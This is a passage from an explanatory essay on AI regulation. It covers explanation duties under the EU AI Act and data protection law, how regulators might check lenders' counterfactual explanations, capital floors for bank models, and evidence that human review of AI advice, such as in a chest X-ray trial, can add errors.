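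Data protection law might also apply if staff followed the score automatically. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital where nurses always follow the score, even though a nurse formally makes each decision.

The manufacturer must satisfy vehicle approval rules for the pedestrian detector, but none of those in the table requires an explanation of why the network detected a particular pedestrian. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle brakes, and for automated driving it would also need a convincing safety case.

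EASA's guidance concerns aircraft, but its separation of audiences would also be useful to the vehicle's manufacturer. A single saliency map on the dashboard would not serve drivers, engineers or investigators well. Drivers need to know when the system works and when they must take over. Engineers need to know which cues the network relies on, such as the kerb. Investigators need the stored images, detections and braking decisions.

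### Do explanation duties protect people?

BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that they do. People who don't know why an algorithm refused them credit, insurance or housing cannot challenge a mistaken or discriminatory decision, and the companies using these algorithms avoid scrutiny. BEUC campaigned for Article 86 on these grounds.

Shortly before the AI Act became law, AlgoSoc questioned how much Article 86 would add if data protection law already gave a right to explanation, though it still expected the article to be useful. The 2025 ruling confirmed the right under data protection law, but only for automated decisions. Article 86 therefore mainly adds a right to explanation when a person makes the decision with AI's help.

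The case against relying on explanations is that a company can satisfy the duty to explain with a plausible account that doesn't reflect how its model works. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, warns that existing techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. If one method gives "short employment history" as the main reason for refusing a loan, and another gives the applicant's postcode, which may stand in for ethnicity, the lender has an incentive to report the first. A lender could also choose the more convenient explanation without intending to deceive, since most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues studied had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations.

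How well the duty protects people depends largely on whether anyone can check the explanation. A statement such as "Your debts contributed 40% of the result" is hard to check because the figure depends on the method and the baseline. It is easier to check "You would have got the loan with €200 less in monthly repayments", since this only requires running the model again. A regulator could sample 100 refusals and test the change stated in each. If all 100 changes reversed the decision, the regulator could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that at most about 3% of the lender's statements were false.

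Many changes would have reversed the lender's decision, so the lender can give a true counterfactual and still leave out the one that would reveal discrimination. Individual explanations can help people correct errors in their own data or decide what to do next, but a regulator has to compare decisions across many applicants to find discrimination.

The institute would sometimes accept a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards. For models that calculate how much capital a bank needs, it suggests limiting their use to certain kinds of risk or setting a floor on their output. If the standard calculation requires €100 million and the floor is 70%, the bank must hold at least €70 million whatever its model calculates. The floor limits the harm from a mistake that nobody has explained, as the radar monitor does in the vehicle.

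A floor is a sensible way to set a bank's capital because it protects depositors from the model's errors on average, but it gives a rejected applicant no way to find out that the lender used the wrong person's payment history. Explanation duties are therefore most valuable where an individual can recognise and correct a mistake, and much less valuable for a pedestrian, who can do neither.

### Doubts about human review

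Many rules rely on a person to catch a model's errors. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after the other requirements are applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness among those requirements. The supervisor therefore has to catch the errors that these measures failed to prevent, which may be the hardest to notice.

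For automation bias, Article 14 requires only that supervisors be able to remain aware of it, but people can know about a bias and still have it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter warns against treating human oversight as a "panacea", partly because reviewers often can't see how a model reached its result.

Aviation regulators share this doubt. EASA (2026) warned in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It recommends asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and how the operator will handle alerts, training and overrides. The FAA adds that when automation takes over a task, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer. A manufacturer therefore can't make an unsafe system acceptable just by assigning a person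 to monitor it.

The chest X-ray trial by Prinster and others shows that doctors' review of AI advice can add more errors than it removes. If an AI system were wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and doctors responded to its advice as those who saw highlighted regions did in the trial, they would correct about 12 of the 50 errors and miss the other 38. They would also reach the wrong answer in about 68 of the 950 cases the AI got right, raising the total from 50 errors to about 106.

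Real results could be much better or worse, because the trial did not reproduce ordinary hospital work. The calculation still shows why an override button is poor evidence of safety. An inspector can confirm in a minute that the hospital's score has one, but the hospital needs something like the staff test described earlier to find out whether nurses use it at the right times.
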